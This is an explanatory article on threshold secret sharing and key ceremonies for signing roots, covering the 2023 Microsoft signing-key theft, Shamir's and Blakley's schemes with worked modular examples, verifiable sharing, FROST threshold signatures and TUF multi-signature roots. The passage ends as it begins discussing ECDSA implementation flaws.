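# Threshold secret sharing and key ceremonies for high-value signing roots

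## Why a signing root needs more than one keeper

Threshold secret sharing divides a secret among several people so that any large enough group of them can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing. A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure in which people create, use, copy or destroy a cryptographic key. Organizations combine the two for keys so important that no one person should be able to use, steal or lose them. The best-known example is the key at the top of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into network addresses.

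That key is a signing key, like most keys guarded this elaborately. The reasons for this protection follow from how digital signatures work.

### Signatures and the chain beneath a root

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check whether the private key produced a given signature on a given message. If someone alters a single letter of the message, the check fails.

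In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 2, the owner raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. To check the signature, anyone can raise 29 to the 3rd power and take the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 2, the original message, so the signature is valid. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so this key is insecure. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number several hundred digits long, which no publicly known method can factor in a practical time on existing computers.

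The mathematics is rarely the weak point. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a key to the combination of a safe, because the strength of the safe no longer matters once an adversary knows the combination. And just as an open safe does not show who entered the combination, a valid signature proves that somebody used the private key but not who used it.

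A verifier is software or a device that checks a signature and acts only if it is valid. It might be a browser opening a bank's website or a phone about to install an update. The verifier needs the right public key for this check, and it cannot simply accept a key that arrives with the message, because a forger can supply a public key too. The usual solution is to store one public key in the verifier in advance. This key is the trust anchor, and the matching private key is the signing root.

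The owner of the root uses it to sign a short statement that another public key, the working key, is valid until a certain date. The private half of the working key then signs everyday messages. A verifier checks each message against the working key, and checks the statement about the working key against the trust anchor. Chains can be longer, but every chain ends at an anchor, which the verifier can't check against anything further.

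With this arrangement the owner can leave the root switched off most of the time. If a thief takes a working key, the owner signs a statement for a new one, and the stolen key becomes useless once its old statement expires or the owner revokes it. The owner can't replace the root this way. A thief who has the root can sign statements for his own keys, and every verifier will accept them. If the owner loses the root, nobody can sign a statement for the next working key, and the existing statements expire one by one. Either way, the owner has to install a new trust anchor in every verifier, which may mean millions of machines that belong to other people.

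### Misuse and loss

The keeper of a signing root can lose the key or have it exposed, and the obvious protection against each danger makes the other more likely. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), one of the two papers that introduced threshold schemes, describes this problem. The most secure plan keeps the key in a single well-guarded place, such as a computer, a safe or somebody's memory, but a breakdown, a sudden death or sabotage can then make the key permanently inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places protects against this loss, but each copy gives intruders another chance to find the key and insiders another chance to betray it.

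Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a key has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed by accident and a 1% chance of being stolen, and that all these events are independent. With three copies, the risk of losing them all in the same year is one in a million, but a thief needs only one, so the risk of theft rises to almost 3%. If the owner instead divides the key into three pieces, any two of which restore it, loss takes two accidents and theft takes two burglaries, so each risk is about 0.03%. Independence is a generous assumption, because a single fire or burglary could affect all the holders who work in the same building.

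The rule in the last case is an m-of-n threshold, which means that using the key takes at least m of the n holders, in any combination. Each holder's piece of the key is called a share, and a group of holders large enough to meet the threshold is called a quorum. Algebra makes it possible to split a key so that m−1 shares reveal nothing about it. The choice of m and n depends on the holders and the dangers they face.

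Shamir illustrated the idea with a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signature key is convenient but easy to abuse, while requiring every executive to take part in each signature is safe but nearly unusable. He proposed giving each executive a magnetic card with one share of the key on it. The signing machine accepts any three cards, assembles the key, signs the cheque and destroys the assembled copy, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The threshold also makes signing harder to block. If everyone must agree, one person can prevent the company from signing, but under a 3-of-5 rule it takes three absent or unwilling holders.

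### Two people, or two parts

The cheque machine combines two safeguards that security rules treat separately. They are easy to confuse because both prevent one person from acting alone.

Split knowledge means that each person knows only part of a secret, and that part alone does not reveal the whole. The *split knowledge* entry in NIST's online glossary gives several definitions, some stricter than others. If one officer knows the first three digits of a six-digit safe combination and another knows the last three, neither knows the whole combination, which satisfies one of the definitions. Yet each officer has only a thousand combinations left to try instead of a million. This would fail the definition that NIST uses for k-of-n sharing, which requires that k−1 shares reveal nothing about the key except possibly its length.

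NIST defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. The definition does not require splitting the material between them.

Two-person control and split knowledge can each exist without the other. If a company locks a sheet of paper bearing a complete private key in a safe, and requires two officers to be present whenever the safe is open, it has two-person control. It does not have split knowledge, because the whole key is on the sheet. An officer who photographs it while her colleague looks away can sign anything alone from then on. In the reverse case, two holders in different cities each keep half of a key and post the halves to a clerk, who joins them with nobody watching. The knowledge is split only until the clerk receives both halves, when he alone has the whole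 key.

Some rules therefore require both split knowledge and dual control. Securitm's *Requirement 3.7.6*, a copy of one rule from the payment-card industry's data security standard, requires them for keys that people handle by hand in readable form. Under dual control, two or more people must authenticate before anyone uses a key. The competence clause in NIST's definition also matters, because a second person who cannot tell a correct procedure from an incorrect one adds very little control.

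Both safeguards are weakest while the key is whole, as it is inside the cheque machine during signing. A hardware security module (HSM) protects the key at that point. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry describes a physical computing device that safeguards keys, performs cryptographic operations, and is tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant. In practice, the key stays inside the device and only signatures come out. A thief who reaches an HSM cannot take the key in readable form, but without further controls he can have the device sign whatever he submits. Owners of high-value keys therefore configure their HSMs to stay inactive until a quorum has presented its credentials.

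### The Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, intruders who had obtained a single private key read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals who used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private-sector members, attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group with links to the Chinese government, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

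Microsoft used that key to sign access tokens, the small files which show that a user has already logged in. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains that signed tokens are attractive because any server can check one for itself, so the login system need not circulate a list of all the genuine tokens. But a token that a thief signs with the real key passes the same check, and the servers have no list to show that it was never issued. For the servers that accepted these tokens, the key worked as a signing root, with no higher key above it.

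The signing key that Storm-0558 acquired should have opened only consumer accounts. Microsoft used separate keys for its consumer and enterprise customers, but from 2018 it published the public halves of both through one common service. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company's software library checked that a signature was mathematically valid but left each application to check that the key had authority over that kind of account. Developers of the mail system, which moved to the common service in 2022, assumed that the library did both. As a result, the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded, the consumer key gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account, and the group could also have used it against other Microsoft and third-party applications. Part of the damage therefore came from faulty verification,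 which no custody arrangement for the key would have corrected.

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but missed that date. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until a replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021. The company then stopped replacing them. It had no automatic alert for the age of active keys. According to the Board, the stolen key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process or installed such an alert.

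When the Board finished its review in March 2024, neither it nor Microsoft knew how or when the thieves had obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created and an adversary with a quantum computer that could break the key's cryptography. In September 2023 it announced a probable explanation. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, the automatic snapshot of its memory had included the key by mistake, and staff had moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the group had compromised an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had not found any snapshot containing the key. It still favoured the theory that operational errors had let the key out of its secure environment, but it had no logs that could show this. The Board noted that nobody could say whether the group had taken other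 keys as well. It considered losing a key by unknown means much worse than losing it by known ones, because the owner cannot tell whether the same weakness still exists.

A quorum would not necessarily have prevented all this. A service that signs tokens for millions of people cannot assemble three officers for each login, and none of the eight mechanisms that the Board recommends for cloud identity systems is a human quorum. The Board does recommend replacing keys automatically and often, narrowing the scope of each key, and storing keys in isolated systems such as HSMs, though it cautions that traditional HSMs may not handle some volumes of work. The case for shared custody applies to the root key, one level above the working keys. A root that people activate a few times a year can certify working keys that last only weeks, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. However, this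 moves the problem to the root, which becomes the main target for theft.

Anyone who relies on such a root can reasonably ask its owner three questions. The first is who can use the key, and how many of them it takes. The second is who can recover it after a fire, a death or a broken device, since anyone who can restore a key from backup may also be able to steal it. The third is how outsiders, who see only a public key and some signatures, can know that the owner followed the rules. Microsoft's customers had no way to know this in 2023. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for a detailed log of access to its mailboxes and had written its own alert to monitor that log.

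## Splitting a key into shares with Shamir's scheme

A private key is a long number. Cutting that number into pieces and giving one to each holder is insecure because each piece reveals part of the key, as half a safe combination would. Suppose an owner cuts a 128-bit key (a string of 128 zeros and ones) into four 32-bit pieces for four holders and wants all four to be necessary. Three holders who pool their pieces lack only 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys. A computer that tests a million keys per second can try them all in 72 minutes. Someone with none of the pieces would need about 10²⁵ years on the same computer.

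### Random masks

A better method masks the whole key with random numbers. In *How to Keep a Secret Alive*, Chaum traces it to a 1970 IBM report by Horst Feistel. Karnin, Greene and Hellman give its general form in *On Secret Sharing Systems* (1983).

Suppose the key is 42 and the possible keys are the numbers from 0 to 96. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The dealer, the person or device that creates the shares, draws two random numbers called masks, 88 and 15, and gives one to each of the first two holders. The dealer then adds both masks to the key to get 145, which is 48 modulo 97, and gives 48 to the third holder. To recover the key, the holders compute 48 − 88 − 15 = −55 and add 97 to get 42.

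Any two holders together learn nothing about the key. The holders of 88 and 48 can work out that the key plus the missing mask is 57, but the mask could equally well be any of the 97 numbers, so the key could be too.

However, all the holders must take part, so the loss of one piece destroys the key. Karnin and colleagues call this the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats punch cards. The owner could set a threshold by splitting the key separately for every possible quorum. A 3-of-5 rule has ten quorums and each holder belongs to six of them, so each holder needs six pieces. A 6-of-11 rule has 462 quorums, and each holder needs 252 pieces. Shamir opens his paper with a puzzle that has the same numbers, in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist needs 252 keys.

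### Points on a curve

Shamir's scheme replaces all these pieces with one number per holder. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general m points determine a polynomial of degree m−1, a formula whose highest power of x is m−1. With one point fewer, the curve could still have any value at any other given x.

For an m-of-n threshold, the dealer first picks a prime number p that is larger than both the secret s and the number of holders. The dealer then draws m−1 random coefficients between 0 and p−1 and forms the polynomial

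f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹ (mod p).

The secret is the constant term of the polynomial f, which is f(0). Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on, but nobody receives f(0).

For example, a 3-of-5 split of the key 42 modulo 97, with random coefficients 17 and 5, uses the polynomial f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x². Holder 3's share is f(3) = 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, or 41 modulo 97. The five shares are 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58.

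To recover the key, three holders need the value at zero of the only parabola through their points. Lagrange interpolation gives this value directly, by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. Holder i's weight is the product of the fractions j/(j−i), one for each other holder j who takes part. If holders 1, 3 and 5 meet, their weights are:

- for holder 1, 3/2 × 5/4 = 15/8, which is 14 modulo 97
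- for holder 3, 1/(−2) × 5/2 = −5/4, which is 23 modulo 97
- for holder 5, 1/(−4) × 3/(−2) = 3/8, which is 61 modulo 97

Fractions become whole numbers here because dividing by 8 modulo 97 is the same as multiplying by 85, since 8 × 85 = 680, which is one more than 7 × 97. So 15/8 becomes 15 × 85 = 1,275, which leaves a remainder of 14. The holders then compute

14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58 = 5,377 = 55 × 97 + 42,

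and the remainder, 42, is the key. The weights depend only on which holders are present, so they need not be secret. Holders 2, 4 and 5 would use 68, 92 and 35 and get the same key.

The wrap-around is essential for secrecy. In ordinary arithmetic, the shares of holders 2 and 5 would be 96 and 252. Since 96 is the key plus an even number, the key must be even. Since 252 is the key plus a multiple of 5, the key must end in 2 or 7, and because it is even, it ends in 2. If the two holders also know that the coefficients are not negative, only seven keys remain possible, from 2 to 62. Modulo 97, these deductions fail because every number is a multiple of both 2 and 5. For example, 43 is twice 70, since 140 − 97 = 43.

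### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose holders 1 and 3 conspire to guess the key from their shares, 64 and 41. For each guess, exactly one curve passes through it and both of their points. The table gives five of the 97 possibilities.

| Guess at the key | The only curve that fits | Holder 5's share on that curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73x + 88x² | 43 |
| 42 | 42 + 17x + 5x² | 58 |
| 43 | 43 + 48x + 70x² | 93 |
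| 44 | 44 + 79x + 38x² | 31 |
| 96 | 96 + 42x + 23x² | 8 |

The dealer was equally likely to draw any pair of coefficients, so the conspirators have no reason to prefer one row to another. Each of the 97 keys is as likely as it was before they compared shares. Shamir's proof applies the same argument to any prime and any threshold.

More computing power does not help conspirators who hold fewer shares than the threshold, because every possible key is consistent with their shares. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. RSA does not have it, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could ignore the shares and derive the private key from the public one. Splitting the key adds no new weakness, but the key is still only as strong as its signature method.

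Perfect secrecy also requires truly random coefficients. If an intruder can predict 17 and 5 because the dealer's random number generator is faulty, they can compute the key from holder 1's share alone, as 64 − 17 − 5 = 42. Even a small deviation from randomness leaks information about the key. For example, a programmer might make the dealer reject zero as the last coefficient because a parabola needs an x² term. Holders 1 and 3 could then rule out the guess 27, because the curve that fits it and their shares is the straight line 27 + 37x.

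Karnin and colleagues prove that perfect secrecy requires each share to be at least as long as the secret. In the example, two conspirators consider 97 keys possible, and a third share reduces these to one, so that share must have at least 97 possible values. Shamir's shares are no longer than this minimum. The dealer can share a long secret without a huge prime by cutting it into blocks and sharing each block separately. Shamir calculates that a 16-bit prime is enough for up to 64,000 shares. Unlike pieces of the key itself, these shares reveal nothing about any block until a quorum combines them.

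### Blakley's planes

George Blakley published a different threshold scheme in 1979, independently of Shamir. For a threshold of three, the dealer picks a random point in three-dimensional space whose first coordinate is the key, and gives each holder the equation of a plane through that point. Three planes meet at the point, which reveals the key. Two planes meet in a line, along which the first coordinate normally takes every possible value. The dealer must choose the planes carefully. Block (2026), in the university lecture *CS 594*, points out that some sets of planes do not determine a single point, in which case a full quorum cannot recover the key. Two planes can also meet in a line along which the first coordinate never changes, which would reveal the key to two holders. Each share takes three numbers in Block's version, or m numbers for a threshold of m, but only one in Shamir's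 scheme. Karnin and colleagues later described a general method that includes Shamir's scheme as a special case, and they also regard it as a version of Blakley's without the element of chance.

Chaum maintains that he published before Blakley and Shamir, in a February 1979 technical report that described a "partial key" technique in one paragraph and a footnote. But he calls their schemes "far more elegant".

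### Holders with unequal rights

Shamir proposed giving some holders more than one share when an organization does not want to treat them all alike. In a company with a threshold of three, the president might have three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. The president can then sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and three of the other executives can sign together. The disadvantage is that a thief who steals the president's three shares can recover the key.

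Other rules depend on where the holders come from. Suppose a company wants two of its three engineers and two of its three auditors to approve each use of a key, so that neither department can act without the other. No allocation of shares under a single threshold achieves this. Three engineers with one auditor should fail, and so should one engineer with three auditors. But swapping an engineer who is only in the first group for an auditor who is only in the second turns both groups into valid quorums, without changing the total number of shares the two groups hold. If both valid quorums have enough shares to meet the threshold, at least one of the original groups does too.

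Combining the two methods solves this. The dealer uses a random mask to divide 42 into 80 and 59, which add up to 139, or 42 modulo 97. The dealer then splits 80 among the engineers and 59 among the auditors, each with a 2-of-3 threshold. Cryptographers call this a compartmented scheme. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, studied many such rules for the shared control of weapons and other systems.

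### The dealer knows the key

The dealer has the whole key while creating the shares. The dealer can keep a copy deliberately or leave one in a computer's memory by accident, and the shares would not reveal either. Owners of high-value keys often use an HSM as the dealer. It creates the key internally and writes the shares to smartcards, but the holders must then trust the HSM.

The holders can also do without a dealer. Pedersen, in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, shows how a group can jointly choose a secret and distribute it. In a simple version, three holders each pick a random number, such as 30, 60 and 49, and split it among all three with their own polynomial. Each holder then adds the share they kept to the two they received. Adding polynomials adds their values at every point, so the sums are valid shares of 30 + 60 + 49 = 139, or 42 modulo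 97. Nobody has seen this secret, and it is random if at least one holder is honest and the others cannot choose their numbers after learning something about that holder's number. This method suits only new keys, because somebody already knows an existing key.

### False shares

Shamir's scheme relies on everyone reporting their numbers truthfully. If holder 5 hands in 59 instead of 58, the error of 1 is multiplied by his weight of 61, and the group recovers 42 + 61 = 103, or 6 modulo 97. Nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Holder 5 knows what he changed, so he can subtract 61 from the result modulo 97 and learn the real key, while his colleagues are left with a useless one. With a signing key, they would notice that the result doesn't match the public key, but they couldn't tell from three shares alone who had lied.

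The dealer can cheat in the same way. If the dealer gives holder 5 the number 59 at the start, every quorum that includes holder 5 recovers the wrong key. The holders may not discover this for years, perhaps not until a fire has destroyed the only other copy of the key.

In a verifiable scheme, each holder can check a share when it arrives. Feldman, in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, published a method that requires no conversation among the holders. The dealer publishes a disguised version of each coefficient, by raising an agreed number g to the power of that coefficient. For the running example, g can be 16 and the arithmetic for these powers can be modulo 389, because the powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat after exactly 97 steps. The dealer publishes

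C₀ = 16⁴² = 25, C₁ = 16¹⁷ = 370 and C₂ = 16⁵ = 221 (mod 389).

Holder i, whose share is f(i), then checks that

g^f(i) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²) (mod 389).

Holder 3 has the share 41. The left side is 16⁴¹, which is 269, and the right side is 25 × 370³ × 221⁹, which is also 269, so the share is correct. A false share of 40 would give 187 on the left. The equation works because multiplying powers of 16 adds their exponents. The right side is therefore 16 to the power 42 + 17 × 3 + 5 × 9, and that exponent is the dealer's polynomial at x = 3. The holders can use the same test on each other's shares at recovery to identify immediately anyone who gives a false share.

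The published numbers are safe only because it is hard to work out an exponent from its power, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. In the example anyone can find 42 by trying 97 exponents, but this is impractical with numbers as long as those in real RSA keys. Feldman's check therefore removes perfect secrecy, since anyone with enough computing power can work out the key from C₀. This matters little when the key is for a signature method whose public key is g raised to the private key, because C₀ is then the public key.

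Pedersen's scheme keeps perfect secrecy. The dealer creates a second random polynomial, gives each holder a point on both, and publishes numbers that combine the coefficients of the two, so that the published numbers are consistent with every possible key. The second point doubles the length of each share. The scheme still relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. A dealer who could compute them could issue false shares that pass the check, but this ability would not help a thief learn the key.

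In both schemes the holders must all see the same published numbers. Otherwise a dealer can send each holder a different set to match a false share. The holders cannot always settle which numbers are correct by majority vote, because a high threshold is meant to preserve secrecy even against a dishonest majority. Under a 5-of-7 rule, for example, four conspirators should learn nothing about the key, yet they would outvote the other three. Chen and Lindell (2024) construct several versions of Feldman's scheme for this situation and prove them secure in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*.

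### Shares stolen one at a time

A signing root may stay in use for many years, which gives a thief time to collect shares gradually. If the threshold is three, he can steal one share now, another in two years and the last in five, and then reconstruct the key.

Shamir's paper includes a remedy, which cryptographers now call proactive refresh. The dealer replaces the polynomial with another that has the same constant term, so every share changes but the key does not. The simplest way is to add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. Adding 30x + 11x² to the example polynomial gives 42 + 47x + 16x², and the shares change as follows.

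| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 41 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 41 | 92 | 36 |
| 4 | 93 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 37 | 95 |

After the refresh, holders 1, 3 and 5 still recover 42, since 14 × 8 + 23 × 36 + 61 × 95 = 6,735 = 69 × 97 + 42. A thief needs three shares from the same period to recover it. If he stole the shares of holders 1 and 3 before the refresh (64 and 41) and that of holder 5 afterwards (95), he would get 68.

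The dealer can do this without knowing the key, because each holder only needs the amount to add to their share. The holders can also do it without a dealer if each contributes a polynomial with a zero constant term, just as they can create a key jointly. They can use Feldman's check to confirm that nobody has altered the key, because the published number for a zero constant term is g⁰ = 1.

Each holder must then erase the old share, because any three old shares still recover the key, 42. No one can prove that he has destroyed every copy of a share, but Chaum, discussing the related problem of transferring a key to a new group, observes that if fewer people keep their old shares than the old quorum requires, the result is effectively the same as if everyone had destroyed them. Once a thief has three shares from the same period, refreshing does not help, and the owner must replace the key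 itself.

An old quorum can change the holders or the threshold in a similar way. Each member splits his share among the new holders, who combine the pieces into new shares without assembling the key. Wong and Wing (2001), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*, add Feldman's check to this transfer and show that checking the pieces is necessary but not sufficient to guarantee that the new holders have valid shares. For instance, a dishonest member of the old quorum could correctly split a false number instead of his share, and every piece would pass the check.

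### Recovery puts the key in one place

These measures protect the key while it is split, but Shamir's cheque machine has to reassemble it for every signature. Shamir notes that the machine needs no protection against inspection, since it stores no secrets between uses. But it does need protection against alteration. If someone has modified it to save a copy of the assembled key, the thief can get the key the first time an honest quorum uses the machine, and can then sign without any shares. Once the copy has left the machine, neither erasing the key there nor refreshing the shares helps.

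Reassembling the key from its shares is a bigger concern for a key that signs every few months than for a backup that the holders may never need, because each use repeats the risk. One remedy is to combine the shares only inside an HSM. Another is to sign without assembling the key at all. *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem* (Pedersen, 1992) describes a scheme in which a group uses a shared key without compromising the individual parts, so the same parts remain safe to use again.

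## Signing with shares while the key stays divided

A threshold signature lets holders sign without assembling the key, whereas Shamir's cheque machine assembles it every time it signs. Each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a well-documented method for signing with shares while the key stays divided. It comes from the research arm of the Internet's standards community and is not itself a standard. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are unusually easy to divide among several people.

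### A Schnorr signature by one person

The example from the last section already contains a Schnorr key pair. The private key s is 42, and the public key is 16⁴² = 25 (mod 389). To sign a message, the owner of the key:

1. draws a random number r, called a nonce because it is for one use only, and computes R = 16^r (mod 389)
2. feeds R, the public key and the message into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random, and takes the result as the challenge c
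3. computes the response z = r + c × s (mod 97)

The signature is the pair (R, z). The verifier computes c the same way and checks that 16^z = R × 25^c (mod 389).

If r is 55, then R is 249. Suppose the hash function gives c = 11. The response is 55 + 11 × 42 = 517, or 32 modulo 97. The verifier finds that 16³² and 249 × 25¹¹ are both 164, so the signature is valid. Real systems use much larger numbers, and usually points on an elliptic curve instead of powers, but the algebra is the same.

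The nonce hides the key in the response. If the owner reuses the nonce 55 for a second message, with a challenge of 12, the response is 55 + 12 × 42 = 559, or 74 modulo 97. Anyone can then subtract the first response from the second to get the private key, 74 − 32 = 42. Sony made this mistake with a related signature method, and in 2010 hackers recovered a key it used to sign PlayStation 3 software.

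### How FROST divides the work

The response z is a sum, so several people can each compute a part of it. They need nonces that add up to r and numbers that add up to s. To get the numbers that add up to s, each holder multiplies their share by their Lagrange weight, which they can do without showing the share to anyone.

Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 of the 3-of-5 split want to sign. A coordinator, either a person or a server, passes messages between them. In the first round, each holder i draws two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and keeps them secret. The holder then sends the coordinator two commitments, Dᵢ = 16^dᵢ and Eᵢ = 16^eᵢ, which fix the nonces without revealing them.

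In the second round, the coordinator sends every holder the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder checks that their own commitments are on the list and then computes:

- a binding factor ρᵢ for each signer, which is a hash of the group's public key, the message, the list of commitments and that signer's number
- the group's R, by multiplying together Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ for all the signers
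- the challenge c, from R, the public key and the message, exactly as a single signer would
- their own response, zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc (mod 97), where sᵢ is their share and λᵢ their Lagrange weight

The table shows one signing session, with invented values for the binding factors and the same challenge of 11 as before.

| Holder | Nonces d and e | Commitments D and E | Binding factor ρ | d + ρe | Weight × share | Response |
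|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 7 | 58 and 171 | 3 | 33 | 23 | 92 |
| 3 | 30 and 5 | 262 and 221 | 8 | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 and 20 | 208 and 365 | 2 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Sum modulo 97 | | | | 55 | 42 | 32 |

The coordinator adds the responses to get z = 32. The signature is R = 249 and z = 32, the same as a single owner with the nonce 55 would produce. The verifier runs the ordinary Schnorr check and cannot tell that three people signed. The key, 42, appears in the table only because the table shows everyone's secrets side by side.

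The binding factors prevent a forgery that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr signatures. An attacker who took part in many sessions at once could choose his commitments after seeing everyone else's, then combine the honest holders' responses into a signature on a message none of them had approved. In FROST, each response is valid for only one message and one list of commitments, because changing either changes all the binding factors unpredictably.

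The coordinator holds no secrets and cannot forge a signature, even with the help of m−1 holders. But any signer can block a signature by sending a false response or none at all. Anyone can use Feldman's published numbers to compute 16 to the power of each holder's share, which lets the coordinator identify a false response. For holder 3 this power is 269, and the response of 64 is correct because 16⁶⁴ = D₃ × E₃⁸ × 269^(23 × 11) = 55 (mod 389). The group can then exclude that signer and start again with another holder.

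FROST does not check whether a message should be signed. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each holder's software inspect the message before signing, because otherwise the holders will sign whatever the coordinator chooses.

### Nonces need as much care as shares

A FROST holder who reuses nonces exposes their share, much as a single signer who reuses a nonce exposes the key. Each response is an equation with three unknowns, the two nonces and the share, so three responses made with the same nonces are normally enough to solve for all three. Attackers who already have m−1 other shares can then reconstruct the key.

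Connolly and colleagues therefore require holders to delete their nonces after one use. However, holders have to store the nonces between the two rounds, so a computer restored from a backup made during that interval could reuse them. In the specification, holders also mix fresh randomness with their shares when they create each nonce, to guard against a faulty random number generator.

Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type method, normally derives each nonce from the message and the private key. This is safe for a single signer, because signing the same message twice produces the same signature. If a group did the same, a dishonest holder could request a second signature on the same message and change only his own commitments. The honest holders would then reuse their nonces with a different challenge, which would reveal their shares. FROST uses random nonces instead, and an ordinary Ed25519 verifier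 still accepts its signatures.

### Creating the key without a dealer

FROST protects the key during signing, but not from a dealer who kept a copy. Distributed key generation, the joint method by which three holders turned the numbers 30, 60 and 49 into shares of 42, removes the dealer. To obtain the public key as well, each holder publishes 16 to the power of their number, modulo 389. The published values are 262, 180 and 385, and their product modulo 389 is 25, the public key for 42.

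A dishonest holder might wait for the others' published numbers and then choose his own so that he alone knows the resulting private key. To do this, he must publish a number without knowing its exponent. Komlo and Goldberg's original FROST paper (2020) prevents this by requiring each holder to prove knowledge of the exponent without revealing it. As with Feldman's check, the holders must also all see the same published numbers. For a high-value root, part of the key ceremony's work therefore shifts from guarding one machine to checking several.

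### RSA

RSA signatures can also be divided, but the parts are multiplied instead of added. In the toy RSA key from the first section, the private key is 7 and the signature on the message 2 is 2⁷, or 29 modulo 33. If one holder has the number 2 and another has 5, they compute 2² = 4 and 2⁵ = 32. The product is 128, or 29 modulo 33. Victor Shoup's *Practical Threshold Signatures* (2000) extends this to any m-of-n threshold. Lagrange weights contain fractions, and holders can't divide in the exponent without knowing a secret that would reveal the key, so Shoup multiplies all the weights by a number that makes them whole. The person who combines the parts corrects for this at the end. RSA needs no nonces, so each holder sends only one message and doesn't have to coordinate with the others. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on a trusted dealer to generate the key. Silence Laboratories,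 a company that develops threshold-signing software, describes the alternative, generating an RSA key jointly, as very complex.

### Counting signatures instead of combining them

The owner of a signing root can also use a multi-signature, in which each holder has a complete key of their own and the verifier counts signatures. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates securely, does this for its root role. Its root file lists the public keys that may sign for each role and the number of signatures each role requires, including for the root file itself. Client software comes with a copy of the root file as its trust anchor.

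Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses TUF with five root keyholders and a threshold of three. Each keyholder keeps a private key on a separate hardware token. They created the first root file in a live-streamed ceremony in June 2021 and set it to expire six months later, so at least three of them have to sign a new root file regularly.

The keys listed in one version of the root file authorize the next version. Suppose version 7 lists keys A to E with a threshold of three, and the owner writes version 8 to replace E with F. A client accepts version 8 only if at least three keys from version 7 and at least three from version 8 have signed it. Signatures by A, B and C satisfy both conditions. If the owner replaces all five keys, the new file needs six signatures, three by old keys and three by new ones. The old keys' signatures authorize the change, and the new keys'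 signatures prove that the incoming holders can sign. A client that has been offline for years downloads each version it missed, in order, and checks it against the one before.

Multi-signatures make it much clearer who signed. Each signature in a TUF root file matches a particular key, so everyone can see which holders approved the file, or at least whose keys a thief used. A FROST signature shows only that some quorum signed. The coordinator can keep a log, but a dishonest quorum could falsify it. For example, holders 1, 3 and 5 can use their shares to reconstruct the polynomial, calculate the shares of holders 2 and 4, and produce a convincing record of a session in which 2 and 4 took part. The holders need to sign their messages with separate identity keys to make the log trustworthy.

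Threshold signatures make it easier to change holders, because passing the shares to a new group leaves the public key unchanged, so verifiers don't need an update. However, a quorum of former holders who kept their old shares can still sign. With TUF, removing a key from the root file ends its authority even if its holder keeps a copy, but only on clients that have received the new file. A thief with three keys from version 7 could still send his own version 8 to a client that has not seen the real one.

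The choice often depends on what verifiers can do. A FROST signature works with any verifier that accepts ordinary signatures of the same type. A multi-signature requires a verifier that correctly counts how many different keys have signed. Until 2020, TUF's Python client could count several signatures by the same key separately, so a single key was enough to meet any threshold. Verifiers for the domain name system accept one valid signature from a trusted key and have no rule for requiring more, so TUF's arrangement would not work there without a change to the protocol. Where the owner also controls the verifiers, multi-signatures have the practical advantage that holders can sign on different days, with different devices, and without new cryptography.

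### When the code departs from the proof

Threshold signatures depend on more complicated software, and mistakes in it can remove the threshold's protection entirely. In 2023, two companies disclosed such flaws in threshold software for ECDSA, the signature method that Bitcoin wallets have traditionally used. ECDSA's formula divides by the nonce, so holders cannot simply add their responses as they do in FROST. They need extra encryption, along with several mathematical proofs to check that each holder follows the protocol.

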